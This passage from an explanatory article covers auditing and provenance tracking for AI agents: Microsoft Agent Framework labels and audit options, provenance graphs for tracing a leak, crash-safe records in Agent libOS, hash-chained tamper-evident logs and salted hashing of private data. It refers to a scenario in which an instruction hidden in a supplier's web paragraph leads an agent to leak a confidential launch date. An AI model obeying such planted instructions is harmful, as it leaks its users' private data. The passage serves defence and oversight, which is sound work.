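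The module also has a trial mode, which tracks labels without blocking anything. Microsoft suggests using it to see which calls the policies would have stopped. This is a good way to find labels that are too strict, but it won't reveal a missing one. A private file wrongly labelled "public" breaks no rule, so it won't appear in the results.

Later releases have closed some gaps. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Microsoft's own notes, covers Python version 1.26.0 of 13 November. That version has an experimental function that lets an application label messages from context providers, the components that add background material such as stored memories. When the framework reloads an old conversation, it now gives a cautious label to messages without a valid record. If the saved history has changed or is only partly archived, the framework stops before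 querying the model or acting on an approval.

The notes list these changes to reloaded conversations as fixes, so earlier versions presumably handled such conversations less strictly. The same release stops an agent's approvals from carrying over when another agent uses it as a tool. The release came out almost six months after the first announcement, and most of these fixes concern saved history and approvals rather than the label calculation.

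### Rebuilding a flow after an incident

Some labels will still be wrong, so the company also needs a log to work out what happened. Suppose Priya's launch date appears on the supplier's website. A log of only blocked calls wouldn't help, because the call that leaked the date was allowed. Agent Framework's audit option is on by default, but its description covers only blocked calls and calls that needed approval. Elsewhere, the same documentation describes a record of labels and decisions for each call. A developer should test what the option records before relying on it.

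Wang and colleagues propose recording an agent's run as a graph. Each node is either a piece of data, such as a document or a tool result, or an event, such as a model query or a tool call. Different types of link show that an event used, produced or updated data, that one text derives from another, or that one step caused the next. The graph stores the order of events only as timestamps, because an earlier step did not necessarily influence a later one.

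With such a graph, an investigator can proceed as follows:

1. Find the tool call that sent the date, and the model query that proposed it.
2. Follow the links backwards from that query, for example to a memory, then to the summary it came from, and finally to the plan.
3. Rerun the query without one item at a time, with the tools disconnected, to see which item made the difference.
4. Follow the links forwards from the plan to every other memory, file and agent that received text from it, and correct the labels there.

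The second step finds everything that could have contributed, which may be a long list. The third step narrows the list but requires at least one rerun per item, and more if the model's answers vary between runs. Like NeuroTaint's removal test, the third step can miss a cause that appears in two documents.

Links also differ in reliability. The application can record directly that a query used a certain document, but people must infer from reruns or judgement whether the document changed the answer. The agent's account of why it acted is the weakest evidence, since a model may cite a passage it did not use. Wang and colleagues recommend recording which kind of evidence supports each link, so that an investigator does not mistake the agent's explanation for an observation.

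A crash can leave a gap in the record where an investigator needs evidence. If the agent's computer fails just after the mail server accepts a message, an ordinary log may contain no trace of the message. Agent libOS records that a message is about to be sent before it contacts the server. After a restart, it marks the outcome "unknown" unless it can obtain proof of what happened, and it does not send the message again.

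Zhang tested Agent libOS on 33 scripted tasks. It allowed none of the unauthorized actions in them, and every action it carried out had a matching audit record. It also passed all six crash tests in the main series. These are small tests of the system's own rules, and they cover only actions that go through it. A program that bypasses Agent libOS leaves no record, so its actions don't count against these results.

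A log's completeness is hard to measure because the log doesn't show what is missing. Wang and colleagues suggest running known tasks on a reference system that records everything, then checking how much of that record the tested system captured. None of the 25 benchmark entries they catalogued covers the whole chain, from the first document through memory and other agents to the final action and its repair. They found the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some.

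### Tamper-evident logs

An employee who caused a leak may also be able to edit the log. None of the systems Wang and colleagues surveyed reported protection against this. Agent libOS has no such protection either, and Zhang says an administrator with database access can change the records.

The usual remedy in other software is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash $h_i$ depends on the entry's content $r_i$ and on the hash before it:

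$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

$H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two values. Anyone who alters or deletes an old entry changes all the hashes after it. An administrator could recalculate the whole chain, so the application has to send the latest hash regularly to somebody the administrator doesn't control, such as an outside auditor. If it sends the hash every hour, an administrator can still rewrite the last hour of entries without detection.

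Such a chain proves only that nobody changed the entries later. If the application recorded the supplier's paragraph as "trusted", the chain preserves that mistake. It also can't show that the application recorded everything.

### Costs and private data in logs

Few measurements exist of the overhead these records add. Microsoft says its module adds work to each tool call but gives no figure. Zhang counts tokens but makes no claim about how much Agent libOS slows an agent down. The timing of NeuroTaint's audits is a rare exception.

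Storage can be estimated from the way agents work. The application sends the whole conversation with every query, so a log that copies each query in full stores the early messages again and again. If each of $n$ steps adds $m$ tokens, the two ways of logging need

$$m\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2} \quad \text{or} \quad mn$$

tokens, depending on whether the log copies every query or stores each message once and refers to it afterwards. For 20 steps of 1,000 tokens, that is 210,000 or 20,000.

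Keeping a full copy of every prompt is wasteful, but it takes little space. Zhang's 12 tests with a real model used about 3.9 million input tokens over 189 model calls, or about 15 megabytes at roughly four bytes per token. The larger problem is that each copy of Priya's plan is another place it can leak from.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend storing as little as possible, restricting who can read the log and deleting entries after a set time. Agent libOS can reduce old model and tool records from full text to a summary and then to a hash while keeping the links between records, but this feature is off by default. According to Releasebot, workflow traces in Microsoft's November .NET release no longer include inputs, outputs or message contents, even if a developer had turned on the option to include them. The separate option to record an agent's chats is unchanged, so prompts may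 still end up in another log.

Keeping only hashes has a weakness when the data is short. If a record contains just the hash of the launch date, anyone with the log can hash all 365 dates of the year and see which one matches. The application can prevent this by adding a long random value $s$ to the data before hashing it:

$$c = H(s \,\|\, \text{data})$$

The log contains only $c$, and the application keeps $s$ and the data elsewhere. This also eases a conflict that Wang and colleagues point out between deleting private data and proving that nobody has changed the log. When the data must be deleted, the company deletes $s$ with it. The chain can still be checked because it was built from $c$, but nobody can then find out what the deleted data was.

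Any text that remains in the log needs its original labels. Otherwise, an engineer who asks an agent to investigate the leak would give it the supplier's paragraph as part of a trusted company record, and an instruction hidden in that paragraph could take effect again.
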